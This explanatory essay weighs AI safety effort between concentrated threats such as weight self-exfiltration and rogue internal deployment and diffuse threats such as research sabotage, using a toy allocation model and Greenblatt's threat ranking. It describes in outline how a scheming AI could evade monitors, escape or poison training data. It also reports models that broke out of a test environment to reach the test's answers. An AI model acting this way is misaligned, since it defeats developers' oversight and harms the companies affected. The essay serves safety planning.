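# Dividing AI safety effort between concentrated and diffuse threats

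## What are concentrated and diffuse threats?

AI safety research is the study of the harm that advanced AI systems could do and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those its developer intended. Researchers worry most about scheming, in which an AI deliberately and secretly pursues goals its developer would reject. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris use the word more narrowly in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), for a model that chooses its actions to maximise its chance of eventually seizing power. Such a model would be harder to handle than a merely faulty one, because it would hide its aims and sabotage its developer's tests of whether it is safe.

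Developers have two lines of defence against a schemer. Alignment is the attempt to build models that do not scheme, while AI control aims to prevent catastrophe even if the AI is trying to cause it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, whose nonprofit did much to found the field of AI control, compare it to the way a careful company treats its staff. The company cannot be certain that every employee is loyal, so it arranges its systems so that a few disloyal ones could not ruin it. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, similarly told Fortune that the company still needs a way to limit the harm if alignment fails (*Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026). However, in *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own AI agents, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues expect control to become infeasible for vastly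 superintelligent systems.

The danger is still mostly hypothetical. Phuong and colleagues knew of no natural example of an AI coherently pursuing the goals they guard against. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over a million coding tasks, and that most of the events it flagged came from agents that misread their instructions or tried too hard to finish the job. This is decent evidence about recent models but weaker evidence about later ones, because a model that was good at scheming would do little that a monitor could flag.

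### Why the danger begins inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before releasing them. It has grown quickly. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

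Developers hand over this work because AI agents are fast and cheap, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. They have a further reason to hand over safety research, because a shortage of labour holds it back more than it holds back security work, as Greenblatt notes in Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (2025). Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues observe in *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (2026) that most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, plan to have AI systems do part of the alignment research.

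The abilities that make an AI useful can also make it dangerous. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that an AI able to do alignment research on its own may already be able to cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. Developers can't simply isolate such an AI, because agents need deep access to company systems to do their jobs.

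An incident from July 2026 shows what can go wrong before a model is released. OpenAI reported that internal models had left an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools, where the answers to the test were stored. Cheating on a test is far less serious than plotting to take power, but the models still damaged another company's security. Transformer points out that the public never had access to either model.

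### A few acts or a great many

A concentrated threat is a route to catastrophe that needs only a few harmful actions by an AI, while a diffuse threat needs many, each of which may look like an honest mistake. Terekhov and colleagues credit the distinction to a 2025 piece by Vivek Hebbar, a Redwood researcher and one of their co-authors.

Self-exfiltration is the clearest example of a concentrated threat. The AI copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers outside the developer's control, and one successful transfer is enough to cause the harm. The standard example of a diffuse threat is research sabotage, in which an AI deliberately spoils research it has been asked to do. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses a threat model in which an AI research assistant sabotages safety research at a frontier developer, raising the risk from present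 and future models. Such an assistant might hide an inconvenient result one week and steer a colleague towards a fruitless line of research the next. Each act would matter little on its own, but a year of them could convince the developer that a dangerous model was safe.

The more harmful actions an AI needs to take, the more likely a random review is to include one. Suppose a developer reviews one action in every hundred, picked at random. If an AI needs five harmful actions, the chance that at least one of them is reviewed is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If it needs a thousand, the chance is above 99.9%. The reviewer will therefore probably never see the harmful actions in a concentrated threat, but will almost certainly see several in a diffuse one. Recognising them as harmful can still be very hard. As UK AISI notes, research sabotage is likely to look much like incompetence, so methods built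 to catch clearly incriminating actions may not suit it.

Concentrated and diffuse threats are the ends of a spectrum, and some of the threats that researchers discuss most are hard to place on it. One example is a rogue internal deployment, in which copies of an AI run in the developer's own data centre without the developer's monitoring. Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024) that starting one might take as little as twenty lines of simple code if the model has access to its own weights. But an AI not far above human ability would need a very large number of actions to amass wealth, weapons or influence on a global scale, and under working safeguards each action is a chance to catch it. Starting the rogue deployment is dangerous because it removes the safeguards from all the later actions, so researchers treat the whole route as concentrated.

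Other threats come in both forms. To skew a company's decisions, an AI could tamper with the one safety test a release depends on, or gradually shift the company's culture. Phuong and colleagues, who give both examples, think the gradual approach would be harder for an AI to carry out, because it takes more coordination, but also harder for the company to detect. They use "diffuse" in a second sense, for a single attack whose steps are split among many copies of an AI so that each copy's actions look innocent. Such an attack is still a concentrated threat by the definition above if it takes only a handful of steps and ends in stolen weights, though it is unusually well hidden.

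### Greenblatt's three clusters

Greenblatt groups the threats by what the AI does rather than how many times it does it, and then asks where each group tends to fall on the spectrum.

The first cluster consists of breaches of internal security rules. By rules, Greenblatt means well-defined properties that a developer must maintain at all times: monitoring covers every AI agent, models never run outside the company's servers, and agents hold only the permissions they have been given. The cluster includes rogue internal deployment, self-exfiltration, undeclared training runs and the theft of algorithmic secrets. Many of these breaches would not require hacking in the usual sense. The cluster is near the concentrated end because most of the breaches would need only a few actions, and an AI could attempt them during fairly routine work.

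The second cluster is sabotage of important work, meaning work that affects the risk from AI, such as safety research, code that secures the developer's systems, or the training of the next model. An AI could underperform generally or aim for a particular result, such as a hidden flaw in its successor. It would usually need to behave badly many times to achieve much, so this cluster lies mainly towards the diffuse end.

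The remaining category is harmful side effects, which are harms that come from something other than the quality of the work. An AI might talk employees out of their safety concerns, or earn money and use it to fund harmful projects. Most of these harms also require many actions. Greenblatt expects reasonable monitoring to catch crude cases, such as terrorism or open hacking, and thinks gradual influence over people is the most likely to go undetected.

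Greenblatt uses the clusters to rank threats, with rogue internal deployment at the top, but concedes that the boundaries between them are fuzzy. Threats in different clusters can also contribute to one another. For example, a diffuse campaign of quietly weakening security code over months can make a later, concentrated attack easier. Some threats fit the scheme poorly. Phuong and colleagues divide the field into loss of control, work sabotage and direct harm, which includes the permanent destruction of a critical asset, such as every copy of a new model's weights. Such destruction could take very few actions and need not involve rogue deployment or spoiled research.

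### Speed of harm and the timing of review

Developers can put effort into three broad kinds of safeguard. Containment uses security measures to keep an AI, its weights and its permissions within set limits. Action-level monitoring reviews each action an AI takes, before or after it takes effect. Research verification checks that AI-produced research is sound. It covers accidental flaws as well as deliberate ones because much bad AI research may be slop, which is work that looks good but is wrong or useless, with no intent to deceive. A checker who finds a broken experiment can reject it without deciding whether the AI broke it on purpose.

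Which safeguards suit a threat depends on how quickly it can cause harm. Greenblatt argues that when a few actions could do something very bad, the developer should sometimes hold suspicious ones until someone has reviewed them, and that this review must be quick to avoid stalling important projects. When harm builds up slowly, work can continue and review can come much later. Google DeepMind draws a similar line by severity. Shah and Flynn would accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions but want high-risk ones, such as major cyberattacks, blocked in real time. Containment helps most against fast threats, because an AI without access to the weights cannot steal them in the minutes before a review.

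Redwood Research's *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* (March 2026) gives a more detailed account of the timing. It distinguishes the grace period between an attack and the first harm from the rate at which damage then mounts, counting both the harm already done and the growing cost of repair. Late review works as well as instant review if it finishes within the grace period. It does worst when the grace period is short and damage mounts quickly, and Redwood calls these cases live failures. Stolen weights are the classic example, because nobody can get them back. Checking every action before it runs costs more and slows the work down, so a developer has reason to save it for agents whose permissions would allow a live failure. Redwood says it does not know how much of the total risk comes from live failures.

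Paul Christiano gave an earlier, more mathematical version of the idea in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the most value that any one decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions an AI makes before its developer can retrain it on fresh data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within the order of ρk√T. Roughly, ρk is the damage the AI can do before it is corrected. If ρk is small compared with everything at stake, the developer can let mistakes happen and train them away. The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows, because √T grows more slowly than T. A theft of weights makes ρ enormous, and retraining cannot reverse it.

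However, time is not enough unless the developer can also tell good decisions from bad ones. Christiano warns that where people cannot understand what the AI is doing, things can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Delayed review of slow harm therefore works only as well as people can check the AI's work, which is why defenses against diffuse threats rely so heavily on research verification.

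### Where the rule breaks down

Threats that take only a few acts usually also cause harm quickly, but not always. Greenblatt allows that the sabotage cluster may include critical outputs, where a handful of bad actions would cause serious trouble. An obvious candidate would be a safety test that decides whether a model goes into use. Another exception is highly time-sensitive work, such as fighting a war with AI-controlled robots, though Greenblatt expects this to be a small fraction of use at most.

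A reader's comment on Greenblatt's post objects that some single actions are catastrophic and still leave plenty of time to respond. An AI might produce a batch of data that would make the next generation of models misaligned, but the developer can catch it at any point before training on it. Dangerously insecure code that rarely runs is similar. The objection seems right about timing, but poisoned data is still a serious threat. Shlegeris calls it the most compelling case anyone has offered for an AI causing a catastrophe in few actions. Developers need to review such data thoroughly, but not necessarily quickly.

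The table sets some of these cases side by side.

| Harmful act | Actions needed | Time before harm begins | Cost of finding it late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Few | Very little | No recovery |
| Theft of a key that gives access to paid computing | Few | Very little | Losses so far are permanent, but disabling the key stops the rest |
| Hidden flaw planted in code | Few | Until someone exploits it | None, if found before then |
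| Poisoned data for the next model | Few | Until the developer trains on it and uses the result | None, if found before training |
| Sustained sabotage of safety research | Many | Builds up gradually | Repeated work, and any decisions already based on it |

It is harder to know when to check research for problems than when to check code. Companies usually review code before adding it to their main codebase, so that review is a natural time to look. A commenter on Redwood Research's piece on live failures wondered whether a subtly flawed experiment has any such point, and whether a monitor might have to examine experiments before they start. If later experiments build on a flawed one, the flaw may become harder to spot.

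Greenblatt is not very worried about critical outputs, arguing that they are rare and should be easy for a developer to pick out for closer review. That is plausible while staff still follow the work. But in the same post, Greenblatt anticipates a stage when AIs run most research and development themselves and humans understand much less of what is going on. It is less clear who would notice then that an output was critical.

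## How should belief about the likelier threat change the division of effort?

A developer should divide its safety effort according to how much risk the next unit of effort would remove, which depends on more than how likely each threat is. Even if it thinks diffuse threats are likelier than concentrated ones, they may not deserve most of its effort. Research sabotage, for example, might be so hard to detect that even a large team would barely reduce the risk, or so easy to detect that a small team would nearly eliminate it. In either case, the developer should put much of its effort elsewhere.

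The US Navy faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when it needed an efficient way to find hostile submarines. Its work led to the theory of optimal search, whose history Hong (2026) recounts in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*. A patrol that spends every hour over the most likely patch of sea will soon be re-searching the same water. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains the usual solution, which is to put effort wherever the rate of return is highest at that moment and to spread out as the rate falls.

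### A model with two threats

Suppose that e units of effort reduce a threat's risk from p to p·exp(−k·e), where p is the chance that the threat leads to catastrophe if the developer does nothing about it, and k is the yield of effort. Each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, about a quarter if k is 0.3 and about a tenth if k is 0.1. Hong uses this curve for the chance that a search misses its target. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how an AI company should divide its computing power, uses it for how safety knowledge lowers the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured whether safety work follows this curve, so it is more useful for seeing how the quantities interact than for setting a budget.

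Let the developer have a budget of B units, and let it spend x on concentrated threats and B − x on diffuse ones. With c and d marking the two threats, the total remaining risk is

R = p_c·exp(−k_c·x) + p_d·exp(−k_d·(B − x))

Adding the two risks overstates the total a little, because it counts twice the cases in which both routes would succeed. If the next unit of effort would remove more risk from one threat than from the other, the developer can lower the total by moving effort towards it. At the best division the two amounts are therefore equal:

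p_c·k_c·exp(−k_c·x) = p_d·k_d·exp(−k_d·(B − x))

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

x = [ln((p_c·k_c) / (p_d·k_d)) + k_d·B] / (k_c + k_d)

If the answer is below zero or above B, the whole budget should go to one threat.

In an invented example, the budget is 10 units, and the initial risk is 6% from concentrated threats and 10% from diffuse ones. Effort has a yield of 0.3 against concentrated threats and 0.1 against diffuse ones. The formula gives x ≈ 4.0 units for concentrated threats, which leaves a total risk of about 7.3%. Spending the whole budget on diffuse threats would leave 9.7%, and spending it all on concentrated threats would leave 10.3%.

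The table compares this case with two other invented cases. One swaps the two probabilities, and the other keeps the original probabilities but makes diffuse threats much harder to reduce.

| Case | p_c and p_d | k_c and k_d | Best x, out of 10 | Risk at the best division | Risk with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% and 10% | 0.3 and 0.1 | 4.0 | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Probabilities swapped | 10% and 6% | 0.3 and 0.1 | 6.5 | 5.7% | 5.9% |
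| Diffuse threats harder to reduce | 6% and 10% | 0.3 and 0.02 | 7.5 | 10.1% | 10.4% |

In the last case, the developer puts three quarters of its effort into concentrated threats, even though it still thinks diffuse threats are more likely. It can do so little about diffuse threats that most of its effort is more useful against concentrated ones.

The best division also depends on the size of the budget. In the original case, effort initially removes risk at a rate of 1.8 percentage points per unit against the concentrated threat and 1.0 against the diffuse one. The developer should therefore put its first two units or so entirely into the concentrated threat. After that the rates are equal, and it should put one quarter of each further unit into the concentrated threat and three quarters into the diffuse one. Two developers with the same beliefs but different budgets could therefore be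 right to divide their effort very differently. *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks* reaches a similar result for companies that face both targeted and opportunistic attacks. A company with a limited security budget does best to put most or all of it into defending against one kind.

When there is a lot of effort to divide, most of it should go to the threat on which effort works less well, because the easier threat soon has little risk left to remove. Hong gives an example with two equally likely hiding places, where searching is twice as effective in the second. With plenty of effort available, the best plan puts nearly two thirds of it into searching the first.

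For the same reason, a higher yield can either raise or lower the effort a threat should get. The diffuse threat gets 6.0 units in the original case. It gets only 2.5 if its yield falls to 0.02, because the work achieves so little, and only 3.6 if its yield rises to 1, because those few units do nearly all the work needed. Gordon and Loeb (2002) found a similar result in their model of information security. A firm should not always concentrate on its most vulnerable information, since that may cost too much to protect.

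### How far belief should move the division

The formula uses the logarithm of p_c/p_d, which dampens the effect of belief about which threat is likelier. With the original yields, a developer that doubles its estimate of that ratio should shift ln 2 / 0.4, or about 1.7, of its ten units of effort toward the concentrated threat. Two people whose estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of two should choose divisions that differ by about a sixth of the budget.

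The division depends only on the ratio of p_c to p_d. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 25% that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete will be scheming. If a developer came to think 50% more accurate, both p_c and p_d would roughly double and x would stay the same. The developer would have good reason to spend more on safety overall, but not to divide the money differently. However, research verification also catches slop, which does not depend on scheming, so a developer that doubts its models are scheming has more reason to keep paying for verification than for containment.

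A wrong belief about which threat is likelier adds little risk as long as the developer puts some effort into both. If it divides its effort for the original case but the swapped probabilities are the true ones, the risk is 6.3% instead of the 5.7% it could have achieved. The opposite mistake gives 7.9% instead of 7.3%. Putting all the effort into one threat adds far more risk, 2.4 or 3.0 points in the original case. An even split, which ignores belief, is never more than about 0.3 points worse than the best division in the table. That result depends on the invented numbers, but the risk curve is usually fairly flat near its lowest point, so avoiding extremes matters more than getting the estimates exactly right.

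The same caution applies to any plan based on belief. Hong shows that the plan a searcher thinks most likely to succeed can have a lower true chance of success than another plan, and argues that no method could guarantee the best true chance at every moment. The gap closes as effort grows, since a long enough search finds the target anyway, but a developer racing to release its next model may not have time for such a search.

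The yield of safety work is probably harder to estimate than the probability of a threat. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a partial solution for cyberattacks, which is to model an attack step by step, find the bottlenecks, and send scarce defensive resources there. This could work for self-exfiltration, which has recognisable steps, but it seems less promising for research sabotage, which may not depend on any single step.

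### Threats that interact

The model treats the two risks as separate, but each threat can make the other worse. Sabotaged security work makes escape easier. Conversely, in Redwood Research's post on priorities, Greenblatt describes a severe rogue internal deployment, in which an AI uses perhaps a quarter of the company's computing power unnoticed and can alter any experiment or training run. Such an AI could spoil nearly all of the company's alignment research, and could even more easily tamper with the alignment methods as they ran. Greenblatt considers it quite unclear whether an AI could do this.

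The formula can include a simple version of this interaction. Suppose each percentage point of remaining diffuse risk adds half a point of concentrated risk that containment cannot remove. This has the same effect as raising p_d from 10% to 15%, and x falls from 4.0 to 3.0. An equally strong effect in the opposite direction would bring x back to 4.0. Total risk would then be higher, which strengthens the case for a bigger budget, but the division would not change. So the interaction favours neither threat until somebody shows which effect is larger. Either effect could be larger, because sabotage has longer to do its damage, while a severe rogue deployment could undermine almost every safeguard at once.

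A more serious problem is that the basic search model assumes a target that stays still, while a scheming AI, like a submarine's crew, may choose its route after seeing the defences. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* examines terrorism, where a government and its attackers both divide limited resources among many targets, and each side's best division depends on the other's.

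Suppose now that 6% and 10% are the chances that each route would work if the AI committed to it, and that the AI will take whichever route looks better. Under the original division, the concentrated route has a 1.8% chance of success and the diffuse route 5.5%, so the AI chooses the diffuse one. The developer does better to spend only 1.2 units on the concentrated threat and 8.8 on the diffuse one, which gives both routes the same chance of about 4.2%. The developer's belief about which route the AI prefers no longer affects the division, because the AI's preference now depends on how the developer divides the effort.

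The weight this deserves depends on how well the AI can judge the defences. An agent that helps write the monitoring code may know them well, but one that sees only its own task would have to guess, in which case the original model is more accurate.

### Safeguards that overlap or fail together

Some safeguards work against both threats. A complete record of what agents did can help staff stop an escape and trace how an experiment went wrong. Greenblatt expects that developers will often be able to adapt safeguards built for concentrated failures for use against diffuse ones.

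At the best division in the model, the last unit of effort on either threat removes the same amount of risk, about 0.55 points in the original case. A shared safeguard that was half as effective as the specialised one against each threat would therefore do as well as either. One that was 70% as effective against concentrated threats and 40% as effective against diffuse ones would do better than both, because the two fractions add up to more than one. A developer that plans for each threat separately could easily miss it, because it is less effective than the specialised safeguard against each threat.

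Relying on one safeguard for several purposes, however, gives up the benefit of layering. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every safeguard on its route, so several mediocre safeguards in sequence can add up to a strong defence. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies this reasoning to three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it. The paper finds that investing significantly in all three is usually best.

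This works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide, which is no better than having one safeguard. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as early deception by the model or a sudden jump in its abilities. Three of the methods that are easiest to add to present training share almost all their weaknesses. The analysis is exploratory and leaves out monitoring, so it cannot show how often control safeguards fail together. But the same reasoning applies to control safeguards, particularly where the monitor is a copy of the model it watches.

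If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, and half of those misses come from a flaw they share, together they miss about 5.3%. Adding a third monitor of the same kind would reduce this only to 5.0%. Adding a much worse check, which misses half of all attacks but does not share the flaw, would reduce it to 2.6%. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to favour methods that fail in unusual ways, even over some that fail less often.

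Shared failures need not be technical. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies a method from aviation and other hazardous industries to an AI agent working inside an AI developer. The analyst maps who controls what, then works out how each instruction could go wrong. In one of the resulting scenarios, staff detect an attempt to steal code but put off shutting the agent down because the company is under pressure to finish its research. Another monitor would not help there, but giving the security staff the authority to stop the work might, and it would take very little effort.

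### Minimum outlays, scarce staff and timing

The exponential curve assumes that even the first unit of effort is useful, but some safeguards achieve little until they are nearly complete. For example, if a monitoring system covers most of a company's agents, a scheming AI may act through the unmonitored ones.

Suppose that, in the original case, the first three units of effort on concentrated threats did not reduce risk. The best plan would still put about 6.2 units in total into concentrated threats, leaving a risk of 9.1%, against 9.7% if the developer ignored them. But if the first four units had no effect, the developer would do slightly better to put all its effort into the diffuse threat. A small change in the effort needed before risk starts to fall can thus move the best allocation to concentrated threats from over six units to none, which no comparable change in belief would do.

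Strict safety targets also require a minimum amount of research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a scenario where a regulator limits the monthly chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the risk from the final model would be about 57 times the limit, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. Half as much research would still reduce the risk greatly but would not meet the limit.

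The model also has a single budget, whereas a developer has staff, money and computing power, and cannot freely exchange one for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when it cannot. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it for AI companies' research. The elasticity between researchers and computing power in general is about 2.6, so each can readily replace the other, but between researchers and experiments near the scale of the largest models it is about −0.1, or effectively zero. Which estimate applies depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and safety researchers face the same uncertainty.

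Extra computing power may therefore do little for safety research on its own. If, as Gan assumes, half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, doubling the safety team's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A developer in this position should work out which resource it is short of and compare safeguards by how much risk each removes per unit of that resource. If it is short of people who can judge an experiment, this could rank safeguards very differently than comparing them by risk removed per dollar.

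The model also omits timing. Gan's scenario starts from an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, a judgment borrowed from a forecasting group rather than an estimate. Devoting a constant share of computing power to safety research lowers this to 57.7%. Using more of it early, at the same total cost to customers, lowers it to 51.0%, because early knowledge protects every later model. This assumes that knowledge does not go out of date. The case for acting early is also weaker for action-level monitoring, since reviewing an action today does not protect against a different action next year. The division could also depend on whether the developer would pause for long and whether it is guarding against early AIs or superintelligent ones.

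### When to pay for information

Because so many quantities are uncertain, a developer could study the threats before adding more safeguards. This research reduces risk only if its findings could change what the developer does, and it is worthwhile if it reduces risk by more than the same effort spent on safeguards would.

Suppose the developer thinks the diffuse yield is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.02, and the other numbers are the same as in the original case. If it must decide without knowing the yield, its best choice is close to an even split, and the expected risk is 8.90%. If it could find out first, the expected risk would be 8.72%. That reduction is worth a little under half a unit of effort, so the developer should run a study if it takes less effort than that, and otherwise put the effort into safeguards. Learning which threat is likelier, when the original and swapped probabilities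 seem equally plausible, would be worth about a third of a unit. Both figures are for perfect information, so a real study would be worth less.

Gan finds a sharper contrast in a model where a regulator must choose a rule for dividing computing power before it knows how safety research works. In the worst of the 13 possibilities considered, the chance of catastrophe is 5.90 percentage points higher than it would be under an informed regulator. Learning whether safety research is weak leaves that gap unchanged, because the best rule within the regulator's budget is nearly the same either way. Learning whether safety work also speeds up capability research reduces the gap to zero, because the answer changes how much of the budget each rule uses and so which rules the regulator can choose. The model assumes free and perfect information, but the results suggest that a developer should first investigate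 the questions whose answers would change its plans, which may not be the ones it is most unsure about.

Some information takes little effort to gather. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used the same method of hazard analysis on the company's own services. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Real incidents also provide evidence. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, which one of its researchers carried out with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But developers learn mainly about concentrated threats from incidents, since a break-in has an identifiable victim and date. Successful research sabotage may never be discovered,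 so developers will probably have to search for evidence about it. Otherwise they may conclude that break-ins are the likelier threat because they hear about more of them.

Tests of the AI itself can mislead. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) notes that a more capable AI has an incentive to underperform if a lower score earns it more access. It also describes a trade-off between narrowing the developer's uncertainty about an AI's bias and improving the AI's expected alignment, so learning more about an AI does not necessarily make it safer.

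A developer also does not have to wait for the results before it starts. In all three cases in the table, the best division gives at least 4.0 units to concentrated threats and at least 2.5 to diffuse ones. A developer unsure which case it is in could spend those 6.5 units immediately and hold back the remaining 3.5 until it knows more.

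## What order do control researchers propose?

In Redwood Research's 2025 post on priorities, Greenblatt ranked the threats but did not specify how much effort each should get. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from Greenblatt's three clusters.

| Rank | Priority | Harmful actions the threat needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent or catch rogue internal deployments | Few |
| 2 | Get useful, unsabotaged work out of AIs, starting with safety research that is easy to check | Many |
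| 3 | Prevent or catch other security failures, including self-exfiltration | Few |
| 4 | Prevent substantial manipulation of people | Many |
| 5 | Stop AIs from sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on tests of their abilities, or from manipulating experiments on them | Few, if a decision depends on one test |
| 6 | Get useful, unsabotaged work on tasks that are hard to check | Many |
| 7 | Prevent gross side effects, such as terrorism or open hacking of other organisations | Few |

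Greenblatt orders threats by how much damage each could do and how hard it would be to prevent. Concentrated and diffuse threats more or less alternate in this order, so neither kind as a whole comes first.

### Inside the data centre or outside it

Redwood's researchers think an AI still running on its developer's machines is more dangerous than one that has escaped. Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, gave the basic reason in an early 2025 interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Shlegeris imagines a company that can run 100,000 copies of its newest AI, each working about 15 times as fast as a person. An AI that escaped would start with no money, computers or important secrets, and might find enough hardware to run ten copies, whereas one that took over the data centre would already have the hardware it needed. Shlegeris considers both threats very serious.

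Greenblatt adds a second reason, that a rogue internal deployment would have access an escaped AI would lack. A severe one, with a quarter of the company's computing power and the ability to alter other programs, would effectively control the company's core operations. It could also design biological weapons, plan cyberattacks or do its own AI research. Rivals with similar models and far more computers would probably outpace an escaped AI.

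In the worst case, a rogue deployment using a quarter of Shlegeris's imagined data centre would run 25,000 copies, 2,500 times as many as the escaped AI could. But one that could use only a ten-thousandth of the company's computing power without being noticed would run just ten, the same as the escaped AI. If it could alter training runs, it would still be very dangerous. Without that permission, it might be less dangerous than an escape, because the company could shut it down once someone noticed. The argument for ranking rogue internal deployments first therefore applies to large deployments with wide permissions. Shlegeris's 2024 post for Redwood Research used "rogue deployment" for any running copy of a model without its safety measures, inside or outside the company. Greenblatt's ranking separates internal from external deployments and places useful work between them.

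Greenblatt thinks a company could most plausibly lose track of a quarter of its computers once AIs run most of the research. The AIs could work quickly and coordinate well enough to stay ahead of people checking whether the records agreed. Sustaining this deception would take roughly the same abilities as automating much of AI research, so AIs would tend to become capable of both at about the same time. Even so, Greenblatt wants security experts to study whether such deployments are viable. The threat ranks first more because of how bad the outcome would be than because of any evidence that it is likely.

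Escape still ranks high because an escaped AI could overcome its lack of hardware, for example by allying with a government that had plenty of computers but had failed to steal the model. If attack were much easier than defence, even a few copies could be lethal. But escape would add much less danger if the model's weights were already public or stolen by many groups, although Greenblatt would still rather have people holding the weights than a rogue AI.

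### Why easily checked safety research ranks so high

Sabotage ranks second because developers will rely on AI-produced work to reduce all the other risks. In Greenblatt's preferred plan, a developer first does safety research using AIs that it controls but does not trust. That research helps it build an AI that is more capable than people, though not vastly so, and that it has good reason to trust. The developer then gives that AI the job of making later systems safe. Sabotage could make this plan fail by leaving the trusted AI misaligned or by weakening the controls on AIs before the handover. It could also help a takeover directly, for instance by undermining the safeguards on military robots, but Greenblatt worries less about that.

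Within the second rank, easily checked safety research, mostly ordinary machine-learning experiments, comes first because the plan depends on it most directly. A wider range of software work comes next, including security improvements, demonstrations of dangerous abilities and the production of training data. Partly checkable work outside software, such as defences against biological weapons, comes third. In weapons research, Greenblatt thinks avoiding sabotage matters more than getting useful results.

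Hard-to-check work, such as strategic advice or research on confusing conceptual questions, is only sixth. Greenblatt says it would help substantially but that the minimal version of the plan can do without it. The second claim may be the weakest step in the argument. Before a developer hands over control, someone has to judge whether the AI deserves it, and no simple experiment settles the question. If people need AI help to make that judgement, the plan depends on hard-to-check work.

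Gross side effects come last because Greenblatt thinks they are plausibly very easy to stop. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is some evidence against this, though it did far less harm than the side effects Greenblatt had in mind.

### How the order depends on a pause

Greenblatt's order is for a developer willing and able to pause for about six months to reduce misalignment risk. If the developer is less willing, useful work moves above rogue internal deployments. If a pause of more than five years is likely, preventing self-exfiltration might move above useful work, although the developer should still prioritize any AI work that helps prevent escape.

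For a less willing developer, the argument is that it might be unable to prevent rogue internal deployments at all. It would then do better to put its effort into something achievable, such as helping a team get good research out of the AI. This fits the earlier model, in which the budget is small and a safeguard achieves little until it is nearly complete. However, a severe rogue deployment could spoil that research too, so the research might not stay useful for long.

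Timing partly answers that objection. If severe rogue deployments become plausible only once AIs run most of the research, work done before then keeps its value. The argument is much weaker after that, because a developer that cannot tell what is running in its own data centre has little reason to trust the research produced there. An unwilling developer should therefore get as much useful work as it can early on, while still taking any easy measures that make a rogue deployment harder to hide.

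Greenblatt argues that an escaped AI could prevent a long pause or make it unworkable. Suppose an AI escapes with enough hardware to run ten copies of itself and doubles its computing power every four months. After six months it could run about 28 copies, still trivial beside the company's 100,000, but after five years it could run about 330,000. An escape also matters more during a pause because the escaped AI stays close to the best model, whereas it would otherwise soon fall behind as developers built better ones.

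The growth rate in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the AI doubled its computing power only once a year, it would have 320 copies after five years. Greenblatt's reasoning holds if an escaped AI could earn or steal computing power quickly, and nobody knows whether it could. Another reason for useful AI work to fall in the order during a long pause is that people would have more time to do the research themselves.

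Later in 2025, Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* described several levels of political will that help show where each order applies. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work, so preventing escape might rank above getting useful work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and the 2025 ranking gives no clear advice for that range. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. A company at the lower end of that range could not pause for six months without losing its lead. In Plan D, a small team works inside a company that gives it little support, and getting useful work should come first.

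Redwood's researchers do not seem to expect most companies to meet the condition. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he had become much more pessimistic about how many safety measures companies would have the time or willingness to adopt, even though few of the measures seemed hard. Much of Redwood's work is about what a company should do when very little effort is available. If Shlegeris is right, then by Greenblatt's own rule the typical developer should put useful work first, and the published order suits a more careful developer.

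### What changed in 2026

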